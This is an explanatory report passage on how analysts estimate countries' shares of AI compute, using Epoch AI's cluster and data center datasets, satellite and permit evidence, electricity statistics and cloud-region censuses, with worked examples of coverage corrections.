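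The country recorded for a cluster can also be a guess. Epoch AI placed a group of chips owned by the cloud company Lambda in the United States because most of the company's operations are there. Of the 482 records in Epoch AI's table used for standard analysis, 466 have a country but only 406 have a location, so for at least 60 clusters the table gives nothing more specific than the country. If researchers infer a cluster's country from its owner's headquarters, a share meant to describe host countries will partly describe owner countries.

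### Deciding which entries count

The full dataset had 825 entries, and Pilz and colleagues used 470 of them.

| Step | Entries |
|---|---|
| All entries | 825 |
| Too small or otherwise outside the definition | −99 |
| Possible duplicates | −92 |
| Not clearly a single cluster | −36 |
| Doubtful that the system exists as described | −15 |
| Planned, not yet operating | −113 |
| Used in the analysis | 470 |

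Two news articles may describe the same cluster under different names, so the researchers tried to mark an entry as a possible duplicate only when they thought the chance was above 25%. They also rated their certainty that each cluster existed roughly as described, and excluded any rated below "Likely." A cluster counts as existing once at least 80% of its chips are available for work.

Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) calls for a new record when an upgrade raises a cluster's performance by more than 20% or changes most of its chips. Colossus therefore has one record for its first 100,000 chips and another for the full 200,000. Adding the two would give 300,000 chips at a site that had 200,000, so the analysis drops the older record from the date the newer one begins.

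Ignoring these labels can produce absurd results. TRG Datacenters' ranking, based on 746 entries, put the United Arab Emirates second in the world with 23.1 million H100-equivalents and China seventh with 400,000. Four planned sites in Epoch's table make up about 22.8 million of the Emirates' total. One of them, a campus with a projected 20 million, seems to include two of the others, so the ranking probably counts some unbuilt capacity twice. Third-placed Saudi Arabia's total also comes almost entirely from planned sites, and the ranking appears to count planned American sites as if they existed.

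The number of clusters is also a poor measure of a country's share of AI compute. TRG found 230 clusters in China and 187 in the United States, but the American ones are much larger on average.

### Results of the 2025 dataset

The United States had about 75% of the recorded performance in March 2025, up from about 70% in 2019. China's share fell from about 20% to about 15% over the same period.

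| | 16-bit performance (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 850,000 |
| China | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 110,000 |
| European Union | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 50,000 |

The 75% and 15% are shares of 16-bit performance. In H100-equivalents, China's share could be at most 11%, because these three totals alone add up to 1.01 million. The paper puts the American total at almost 9 times China's, but its figures give 7.7 times in H100-equivalents and 4.8 times in 16-bit performance.

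Part of the gap between the two measures may come from missing information. The paper calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a system's fastest recorded speed by the H100's 8-bit speed. For many Chinese systems, the dataset has a 16-bit speed but no chip type. One anonymized system with 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 16 bits counts as 20,000 H100-equivalents, although matching its 16-bit speed would take about 40,000 H100s. If its chips have a faster 8-bit mode that nobody reported, the entry is too low.

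The dataset also shows why national shares can change quickly. The performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, with roughly half of that growth coming from more chips and half from faster ones. Hardware costs and power needs each roughly doubled every year. Colossus, for example, had hardware worth an estimated $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts. Over the same period, companies' share of recorded performance rose from about 40% to 80%. Pilz and colleagues think this explains much of the American lead, because the companies that dominated cloud computing and AI development were mostly American. The shares of Britain, Germany and Japan, which had been strong in publicly funded supercomputing, shrank.

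Because there are so few large clusters, one entry can move a country's share by several points. Colossus had slightly more 16-bit performance than all the recorded Chinese systems combined. If xAI had kept it secret, the American share would have been about 70% instead of 75%, and China's would have been about three points higher.

China's recorded share rose to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then fell. This is the most striking change in the data, but Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether it was real. One Chinese machine, Sunway OceanLight, accounted for roughly an eighth of all recorded performance at the time. The researchers were unsure whether its processors counted as AI chips, but included it. Without it, China's share would have been nearer 31%.

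Later versions of Epoch's dataset give similar shares. Epoch's figures for May 2025 were still about three-quarters for the United States and 15% for China. *Compute Power by Geography*, a tally of a later version by Visuals for Humans, gives 77.6% and 10.8% of 16-bit performance. It may overstate the American share by counting machines such as Colossus twice, because its 482 clusters are apparently the same 482 records as in Epoch's standard analysis, and later phases have superseded 30 of those.

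Epoch AI has since stopped supporting the dataset and directs users to a database of data centers, which it builds from satellite images, permits and other public documents. The cluster shares therefore describe early 2025. If the world's stock of AI compute has kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it was about eight times larger by December 2026, and nearly 90% of it had been added since early 2025.

### How the dataset treats Chinese systems

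Outsiders can't fully check the Chinese entries. Epoch hides the systems' names and sources and rounds their figures to one significant digit, so a cluster with 15,000 chips appears as 20,000. It does this because some Chinese websites cited in earlier reports later lost information or began serving malware, and because Chinese openness had reportedly declined after American think tanks drew attention to it. Rounding can change a single entry by up to a third, but the errors should partly cancel out across many systems. Trusted researchers can ask for the full data.

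The original announcements are often unclear. Some give a performance figure without the number format. Others give the number of server racks, which researchers can't easily convert into a number of chips. Chinese sources sometimes publish a single total for a computing zone that contains several data center campuses.

Those combined totals are a problem because the analysis counts only entries that Epoch's table classifies as single clusters. It therefore leaves out at least three existing Chinese systems, together worth about 70,000 H100-equivalents. It also leaves out three American entries, from Amazon, Lambda and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, worth about 72,000. The two amounts are nearly equal, but the American one is about 8% of the recorded American total and the Chinese one is 64% of China's.

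The single-cluster rule makes sense for a study of machines that could each train a large model, but less so for a national share, since chips split between two campuses are still in the same country. Restoring all six entries would raise China's share of the combined American, Chinese and EU total from 11% to about 16% in H100-equivalents. The 16% figure is rough because Epoch left some of these entries out partly for lack of detail.

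### Why clusters go unreported

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI cluster performance. They offer several reasons for the gap:

- Publicity can attract customers and investors, but secrecy keeps competitors guessing.
- A hyperscaler may announce its largest cluster and gain nothing by describing the dozens of smaller ones.
- The searches covered English and Chinese much better than other languages.
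- Chinese owners may fear American sanctions or the loss of access to chips.

In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of Chinese supercomputers frequently led the US government to restrict exports to the companies and centers involved, which gives owners reason to fear sanctions if they disclose new clusters. Anyone using smuggled chips has even more reason to keep quiet. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that smugglers may have brought more than 100,000 AI chips into China in 2024, and Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that trade data were consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia.

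Coverage also depends on who makes the chips. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers and benefit when one of them announces a large cluster. Google had long used its TPUs in its own data centers, so it had less to gain from describing them. The researchers compared their chip counts with public estimates of production:

| Chip | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300 | 18% |
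| Nvidia A100 | 8–16% |
| Google TPUs | under 4% |
| Nvidia A800 and H800, sold in China | under 1.5% |
| Nvidia H20, sold in China | 0% |

The H20 count is zero, again because of the single-cluster rule. The researchers had found 30,000 H20s that the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably owned, but left them out because they couldn't tell whether the chips were all in one place.

Coverage varies just as much between companies. The dataset included about 43% of the H100s that Meta reportedly had at the end of 2024, 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. For the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent, the figures were 3% and zero.

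### Correcting for unequal coverage

Low coverage doesn't bias a share if it is equally low everywhere. A dataset that records exactly one chip in ten in every country gives the right percentages. The bias comes from differences between countries. If r is a country's recorded compute and c is the fraction of its compute that the dataset covers, then

true share of country i = (rᵢ ÷ cᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ (rⱼ ÷ cⱼ)

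In an invented dataset, the United States has 75 units of recorded compute, China has 15 and all other countries have 10. The dataset covers 10% of China's compute and 20% of every other country's. Dividing recorded compute by coverage gives 375 units for the United States, 150 for China and 50 for the others, or 575 in all. The corrected shares are 65%, 26% and 9%.

The correction grows quickly as Chinese coverage falls. These figures keep coverage at 20% for everyone else:

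| Coverage of China | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% | 9% |
| 5% | 52% | 41% | 7% |
| 4% | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 3% | 41% | 54% | 5% |

In this example, China's recorded compute is one fifth of America's, so the two countries' actual totals would be equal if China's coverage were also one fifth of America's. For any two countries, the ranking reverses only if the ratio of the leader's coverage to the other's exceeds the ratio of their recorded totals.

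### Testing the American lead

In the dataset, the American total is 4.8 times China's in 16-bit performance, so China would be ahead only if the dataset covered American clusters more than 4.8 times as well as Chinese ones. Pilz and colleagues argue that coverage of the two countries is similar. They compared the Chinese systems in the dataset with an estimate by the market research firm IDC of all the 16-bit computing power in China, and found coverage of between 10% and 20% at the end of every year from 2020 to 2024. That matches their estimate for the whole world.

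Their company figures seem to contradict this. The dataset included about 8,000 of the roughly 540,000 advanced Nvidia chips that ByteDance and Tencent reportedly had, or 1.5%. Coverage was between 17% and 21% for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Apple and CoreWeave together. If these rates were used as national averages to estimate each country's total compute, China would come out well ahead of the United States.

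The company comparison is a poor guide to national coverage because it includes only systems with known chips, and the dataset often lists a Chinese system's performance but not its chip type. The IDC comparison includes those systems, so it is the better test.

IDC's estimate also allows a check that doesn't depend on how much of American compute the dataset covers. It puts China's total at 7.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at the end of 2024. The American clusters in the dataset had 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in March 2025, more than IDC's estimate for all of China. Two more months of growth at China's 2024 pace would have raised its total to only about 8 × 10²⁰.

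The United States certainly had more compute than the dataset recorded. According to public reports, the six American companies had at least 1.55 million H100s at the end of 2024, which is about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or twice IDC's figure for China. Some of those chips were abroad and nobody has verified the reports, but the total leaves out Google's TPUs and every other American owner's chips. IDC would probably have had to miss more than half of China's compute for China to have been ahead. The 100,000 smuggled chips that Pilz and colleagues cite are too few to close the gap, since they would add only 14% to IDC's total even if all of them were as fast as an H100 and IDC missed every one.

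The American lead in early 2025 therefore looks secure, but China's 15% is much less certain. China's true share equals its recorded share multiplied by world coverage and divided by Chinese coverage. Pilz and colleagues put both coverage figures between 10% and 20%, so China's true share could be anywhere from 7.5% (if world coverage is 10% and Chinese coverage is 20%) to 30% (if the reverse is true). The researchers call the distribution "broadly representative," which assumes that the two coverage figures are about equal.

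The chips known to be missing give that assumption some support. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Google had made more than 4 million TPUs, but the dataset includes only 95,000. If the rest were like the TPU v4, which has about 27% of an H100's speed at 16 bits, they would equal about a million H100s. Assuming most are in the United States, adding them would more than double the recorded American total. For China, the dataset lacks about a million H20s, equal in speed to 150,000 H100s, and nearly all of at least 200,000 A800s and H800s. Adding these would also roughly double China's recorded total. The estimates of TPU production are weak, and some of the Chinese chips may already be in systems whose chip type is unknown, so the comparison shows only that the known gaps don't obviously favor either country.

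IDC's figure for the end of 2024 narrows the range. It implies Chinese coverage of 20%, or about 18% if IDC missed 100,000 smuggled chips. If world coverage is between 10% and 20%, China's share would then be about 8% to 17%. Epoch's estimate from customs records, about 10% of the compute added since 2022, falls within that range.

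## Measuring data centers from satellite images, permits and power

Epoch AI's replacement for its cluster list starts from buildings instead of announced chips. A company may not disclose its chips, but a large AI data center covers a lot of ground, needs heavy electrical equipment and usually has cooling machines outside the building. Analysts use the electrical and cooling equipment to estimate how much power the site can supply to its computers, and then how many AI chips that power could run. Because they know where the building is, they can add the result directly to the host country's total.

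### Finding a site and dating its construction

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. Sometimes a report gives only a rough location. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of the county and found large buildings on freshly cleared land. The buildings matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

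To tell a data center from a warehouse or factory, the researchers look for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The same study says that finding data centers from images alone may not be feasible, because many of the buildings look too generic. Even a large site can therefore be left out of the count if it never appears in the news or in public records.

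Images taken over months or years show when workers cleared the land, put on the roof and installed the cooling equipment. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with ten-meter pixels, which are sharp enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimeters. Recent images that sharp can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

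Construction can lag well behind company announcements. In October 2024, the data center company Khazna announced a 100-megawatt AI site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and said it would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but a satellite image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations. The visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures," but the company had also postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026. An estimate based on the first announcement would have counted the site toward the Emirates' compute more than a year too early.

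A finished building may not have its chips yet, so Epoch looks for signs of activity, such as parked cars, water vapor above cooling towers, and the colored smears that spinning fans leave in some images. At Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China, snow had settled in the fan openings of some cooling units in December 2025, according to a copy of Epoch's data published by Globaïa (2026). Warm air from running units would have melted the snow, so those units were probably idle.

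### Estimating power from cooling equipment and substations

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment gives a rough measure of the computers' power. Epoch studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The researchers then calculate:

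IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power available to servers, network equipment and storage. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a data center's total power to its IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies unless it has evidence of a different value.

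The model's estimates can come close to permit figures, as they do for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model predicts a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Few sites allow such a direct check. For others, Epoch AI compared the model's predictions with different evidence, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. The model is probably less accurate on new sites, because Epoch had adjusted it using the same reference data. A further analysis suggests that 80% of Epoch's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 100 megawatts would most likely have between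 71 and 140. Errors of up to a factor of two are possible in principle, because a cooling unit's capacity can vary greatly with how the operator runs it.

Misidentifying equipment can cause a larger error. The researchers initially mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

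A site's power capacity can also be estimated from its substations. At xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the local utility had marked two substations on a satellite image, one with a capacity of 8 megawatts and a planned one with 150. A third substation was about as large as the planned one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. The utility stated a total of 300 megawatts for the site, half of it from the third substation. Epoch's cooling calculations gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts.

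The substation estimate worked because the utility had published the capacity of a similar substation next door. Even an accurate estimate shows only how much power a site could take from the grid. Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an International Energy Agency (IEA) report, note that operators often build larger grid connections than they need at first and fill their data centers gradually. Other sites generate some of their own power, so their substation capacity can be lower than the total power available.

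### What permits and company statements add

Diesel generators pollute the air, so a US data center normally needs an air-quality permit for its backup power. The permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Together, the generators can often meet the data center's peak power demand, but some operators install much less backup, especially at the largest AI sites. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

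Permit applications can reveal a project before its owner announces it. Crusoe, which is developing OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, applied to build a 360-megawatt power plant there five months before OpenAI announced its Stargate construction program, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

But a permit shows what a company is allowed to build, and the company may build more or less. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, yet aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. Plans also change. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but then decided to put the added capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft joined Crusoe in developing a 900-megawatt site next door. An analyst who counted both OpenAI's old plan and Microsoft's project could include capacity that nobody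 intends to build.

Company statements are often the only source for what is inside a building, including the type and number of chips. Epoch therefore compares these statements with permits and images where it can.

### Converting power to chips

Once analysts have a site's IT power, they divide it by the power that each chip needs, including the chip's share of the rest of the server, the network and the storage:

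number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

They then convert the chips to H100-equivalents by peak speed.

Suppose a hypothetical site has a total capacity of 100 megawatts and a PUE of 1.2, meaning that it uses 1.2 watts in total for each watt that reaches the computers. Its IT power is 100 ÷ 1.2, or 83.3 megawatts. The table uses invented figures to compare the results if the site is full of H100s or full of newer chips.

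| | H100s | Newer chips |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 83.3 MW | 83.3 MW |
| IT power per chip | 1.4 kW | 1.85 kW |
| Number of chips | 59,500 | 45,000 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 1 | 2.5 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 59,500 | 112,600 |

The newer chips use more electricity each, so the site can run fewer of them, but they give it nearly twice the computing power. Guessing the wrong chip would therefore change the estimate far more than a small error in PUE would. Treating the full 100 megawatts as IT power would raise either estimate by 20%.

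The figure of 1.4 kilowatts is close to an estimate for a real site. Globaïa's copy of Epoch's data lists 12,963 H100s and 19 megawatts of IT power for the early phase of a Microsoft site in San Antonio, or 1.47 kilowatts per chip.

When nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from its estimates of which chips the owner had recently bought, allowing one quarter for installation. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft data center operating by the second quarter of 2025 has Nvidia B200s, and that a Google data center opening in early 2026 has a mix of two TPU models. The data center figures therefore depend partly on the sales and ownership figures, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Epoch also used its analysis of xAI's data centers to estimate how many chips xAI owns, but it leaves such estimates out when inferring chip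 types to avoid circular reasoning.

### The full calculation for Abilene

The Abilene site is one of the best documented, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives a date for each stage of its construction. Oracle owns the chips there, and OpenAI uses them.

Workers began clearing land for the first two of eight buildings around the end of May 2024. An image from September 26, 2025 shows cars parked neatly beside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still surround Building 2. Four days later, Crusoe announced that the first phase was live, but Epoch counted only Building 1 as operating. Epoch dated Building 2 to December 24, the completion date in a Texas regulatory filing, after checking that the images were consistent with that date.

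Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished in March 2026, but few cars were parked beside them. On April 22 Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operating at Abilene, which matched only the first two buildings. Epoch allowed another month and counted buildings 3 and 4 as operating from May 23. In September an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six buildings, with 618 megawatts, to its customer. That is 103 megawatts per building, which matches the IT power that Crusoe had reported.

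Epoch also had six estimates of each building's total power, including cooling, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some came from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. Epoch settled on 147 megawatts. The dataset's current figure is slightly lower, at 144 megawatts per building (288 for two), or 1.4 times the IT power.

Epoch AI's dataset records 100,800 chips for Buildings 3 and 4, or 50,400 per building. The figures for the whole site imply the same number in each of the others:

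- IT power: 8 × 103 MW = 824 MW
- total facility power: 824 MW × 1.4 ≈ 1,150 MW
- chips: 8 × 50,400 = 403,200
- speed at 8-bit precision: 403,200 × 5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second
- H100-equivalents: 2.02 × 10²¹ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1,019,000

Each chip therefore accounts for about 2.04 kilowatts of IT power. Epoch thinks the first two buildings have Nvidia B200s and the next two have B300s, because the later buildings have the same design but slightly larger cooling units. A mistake about this would not affect the total, since the calculation uses the same 8-bit speed for both chips.

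The dates of the last two buildings are the weakest part of the estimate. Oracle gave no date for them in September. Epoch thought Building 8 looked about as far along in March 2026 as Building 3 had the previous September. It assumed Building 8 would also need about seven more months, so it counted both buildings from November 1. The two buildings contain a quarter of the site's estimated compute. If they were late, the site's total was still about 764,000 H100-equivalents in early November.

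### Epoch AI's data center dataset

Epoch AI launched the dataset in November 2025 with just over a dozen sites. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch's *AI data centers*. It has since grown to 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of total power. Epoch defines a data center as a building with AI hardware, or a group of such buildings, usually within 10 kilometers of each other, that share a hardware owner or an operator.

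Epoch chooses sites mainly by computing capacity, but it accepts smaller ones outside the United States to make coverage more balanced. With some exceptions, it includes only sites that begin operating in 2024 or later. It includes a planned site only if construction has begun and the project has a significant chance of completion. This excludes the rumored campuses that distorted rankings based on the old cluster list.

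Most of the sites are in the United States. Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. The five largest by IT power are also American and together account for 28% of the recorded total:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
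| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Outside the United States, the dataset includes sites in China, Malaysia, Norway and Australia. DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, at 473 megawatts, ranked fifth in the world in Epoch AI's previous list. Its capacity equals 3% of the recorded IT power.

The dataset is better suited to estimating national shares by host country than by chip owner or user. An earlier version listed the country for all 96 sites, the chip owner for 86 and the user for 71.

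Adding up the recorded compute by country would still not give reliable national shares. Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that the dataset covered 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch took the world total from its data on chip sales, because a list of known data centers can't show how much compute is missing from it.

Without any assumption about the missing compute, a country's true share could be anywhere in this range:

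c × s ≤ true share ≤ c × s + (1 − c)

Here c is the fraction of the world's compute that the dataset records, and s is the country's share of that recorded compute. The lower limit assumes that none of the missing compute is in the country, and the upper limit assumes that all of it is. If a hypothetical country has 80% of the recorded compute, its true share is between 37% and 91% when coverage is 46%, and between 63% and 84% when coverage is 79%.

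The extremes are unlikely, but the calculation shows how much any narrower figure depends on assumptions about unrecorded sites. Errors in individual power estimates partly cancel out for a country with dozens of sites, but for a country with two or three, the total is nearly as uncertain as the estimate for one building.

### What images miss

Satellites can't see which chips are inside a building. The choice of chip can change a site's estimated compute several times over, as four sites in Epoch's data show:

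| Site | Estimated chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, United States | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Google Omaha, United States | Google TPUs | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Huawei Ascend | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | 190 |

The figures for Omaha and Horinger come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* and *Huawei Horinger*. Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same power, but Horinger has 2.5 times the computing speed. If Zhangbei had H100s instead of H20s and used 1.47 kilowatts per chip, as the San Antonio site does, it would have about 115,000 H100-equivalents instead of 32,000, but the buildings could look the same from above.

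A building may also be partly empty. For Horinger, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips Huawei's buildings could hold by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the surrounding development zone. If the buildings were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents. In May 2026, a Melbourne data center had more cooling equipment than its 18,400 announced chips needed, but Epoch AI recorded only the announced chips. Even full data centers don't always run at full power, and Epoch AI estimates that their average power consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity.

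Some of the power may go to work unrelated to AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Google's sites around Columbus, Ohio, have more than 1 gigawatt of capacity but use only about 500 megawatts for AI, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Cooling equipment can help distinguish AI from other work. At Horinger, two of the three zones have the heavy cooling typical of AI work, and the third does not.

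Small and shared sites are even harder to measure. xAI rents part of a building in Atlanta, and outsiders can't tell how much of the building's cooling serves its chips. Epoch knows the number of chips there only from documents submitted to a local development authority. Many data centers smaller than 100 megawatts go unnoticed, but together they could hold a significant amount of AI compute.

Large sites can also lack visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard data center can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, yet it has no obvious fans outside. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips use more power. But according to Uptime Institute's *UII Update 461* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive said in January 2026 that the company's next systems could use water as warm as 45°C and would not need chillers, the machines that cool the water. The heat would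 still have to leave the building, but analysts would need to recalibrate any model that relies on counting chillers.

Public records vary widely between countries, and even between American counties. Abilene has permits with blueprints, state construction filings and an owner that reports to investors. At Horinger, Epoch relied mainly on moving fans, water vapor and parked cars to decide which buildings were operating. Its only source for another building there having passed its completion review was a local government announcement. Future capacity is especially hard to estimate without public records, because satellite images can't show a building before construction starts.

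Thermal images may eventually fill some of these gaps by showing which buildings give off heat. That could help show whether a data center is running, though it would not identify the chips inside. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images with pixels as small as 3.5 meters.

### National shares of data-center electricity

Electricity statistics avoid the need to find each building. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that data centers worldwide consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. For the largest markets, it gives the expected growth to 2030 both in terawatt-hours and as a percentage, so dividing the first by the second gives the 2024 level. US consumption, for example, is expected to rise by 240 terawatt-hours, or 130%, which implies about 185 terawatt-hours in 2024.

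| | Electricity in 2024 | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 185 TWh | 45% |
| China | 103 TWh | 25% |
| Europe | 64 TWh | 15% |
| Rest of the world | 63 TWh | 15% |

The IEA's world total rose to 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Other organizations divide the electricity differently among countries. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, put the United States at 256 terawatt-hours and China at 74.4 in 2025, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*. That makes American consumption 3.4 times China's, compared with 1.8 times in the IEA's figures for 2024. Canary Media reported another estimate of nearly 313 terawatt-hours for the United States. Spencer and Singh acknowledge that data on the sector "remain patchy."

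Even perfectly accurate electricity figures would not measure national shares of AI compute, because they cover all data-center work, including video streaming and cloud storage. Our World in Data's *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* (2026) says the data don't allow a separate estimate for AI. The figures also include cooling, which takes about 7% of the electricity in an efficient hyperscale data center and more than 30% in some less efficient enterprise ones. A country with less efficient cooling therefore has a larger share of electricity use for the same amount of computing.

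The remaining difference comes from the chips. In a hypothetical example, country A's data centers use 180 terawatt-hours a year and country B's use 100, so A leads by 1.8 to 1. If 30% of that electricity goes to AI in A and 15% in B, they use 54 and 15 terawatt-hours for AI, and A's lead grows to 3.6 to 1. If A's chips also do 2.5 times as much computing per unit of electricity, roughly the gap between Abilene and Horinger, A leads by 9 to 1 in AI compute.

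The actual estimates also show a smaller US lead over China in data-center electricity than in AI compute. The IEA puts US data-center electricity use at 1.8 times China's, while Epoch's customs-based estimate puts the US share of AI compute added since 2022 at about seven times China's.

Electricity totals also understate the growth of AI, because they include so much conventional computing. Total data-center consumption grew by 17% in 2025, while consumption at AI-focused data centers grew by 50%. The IEA does its own satellite tracking of data centers designed for AI, and found that their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months.

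## Cloud regions and computing rented across borders

A data center's cooling and power supply show roughly how much computing it can do, but not who is using it. Cloud companies rent chips to customers in other countries, so a developer in Paris can train a model in Virginia. The companies advertise where they rent out computing and which types of chip are available in each place. Researchers have used these listings to map AI compute by host country, but nobody publishes comparable listings of the customers.

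### Counting cloud regions

A cloud region is a group of connected data centers that a provider rents out under one name, usually that of a nearby city. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, was the first census of these regions for AI. It covered six large providers: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. For every region offered in October 2023, the researchers checked websites and customer interfaces to see whether a customer could rent any of five Nvidia chips there. These were the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020, the H100 from 2023, and the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for China. No region offered the A800 or H800.

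The census found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 30 of those countries had at least one region with Nvidia chips from the list. The researchers sorted the world into three groups by the best chip available. The United States, China and 15 other places make up the "Compute North," which has A100s or H100s, chips suited to training. The 13 countries of the "Compute South" have only V100s, which are better suited to running models than to training them. All remaining countries belong to the "Compute Desert."

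National shares of cloud regions depend heavily on which chip the analyst looks for:

| Regions counted | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 187 | 14% | 19% | 66% |
| 101 with any of the five chips | 22% | 27% | 51% |
| 81 with V100s | 21% | 23% | 56% |
| 48 with A100s | 38% | 19% | 44% |
| 9 with H100s | 89% | 0% | 11% |

None of these percentages is a share of compute. A count of regions or chip types does not measure the number of chips, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledge. If country A had five regions with 1,000 H100s each and country B had one region with 95,000, country A would have 83% of the two countries' regions but 5% of their chips.

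The researchers tried to fill this gap by interviewing ten experts, including three from large cloud companies. None was willing or able to give numbers, because the companies treat the quantity of chips in each region as highly confidential. But the experts generally agreed that an American region was likely to have more chips of a given type than a region elsewhere. China's lead in the second row is therefore poor evidence of a lead in compute. In the list of clusters that Pilz and colleagues compiled for early 2025, the United States has nearly five times China's 16-bit performance.

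The census also leaves out Google's TPUs, clusters that companies build for themselves, and government supercomputers. Finland, for example, falls in the Compute Desert because its one cloud region had none of the five chips, yet it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD chips.

The interviews suggest why older chips are spread more evenly across countries than new ones. Voice assistants and similar services respond faster when the chips are near the user, so providers put chips for running models in many countries. Training can happen far from the user with little loss of performance, and providers save money by concentrating the best chips in a few places. Developers elsewhere have often sent their training to cloud regions in the United States, so the American share of training compute is larger when counted by where the chips are than by where the developers using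 them are.

### Later surveys of cloud regions

The same researchers later added three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. In *人工智能计算主权*, a study of "compute sovereignty," Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu consider where AI data centers are and the home countries of the companies that own them and of those that supply the chips. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they counted 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training.

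The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. These counts can be a poor guide to AI compute. In the cluster list for early 2025, the EU's recorded 16-bit performance was only about 6% of the American total.

Adding an ownership requirement changes the result much more than adding providers did. ITPro reports that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have both data centers on their territory and a domestic company that owns them. The number is low partly because the census covers nine large providers and misses small domestic ones.

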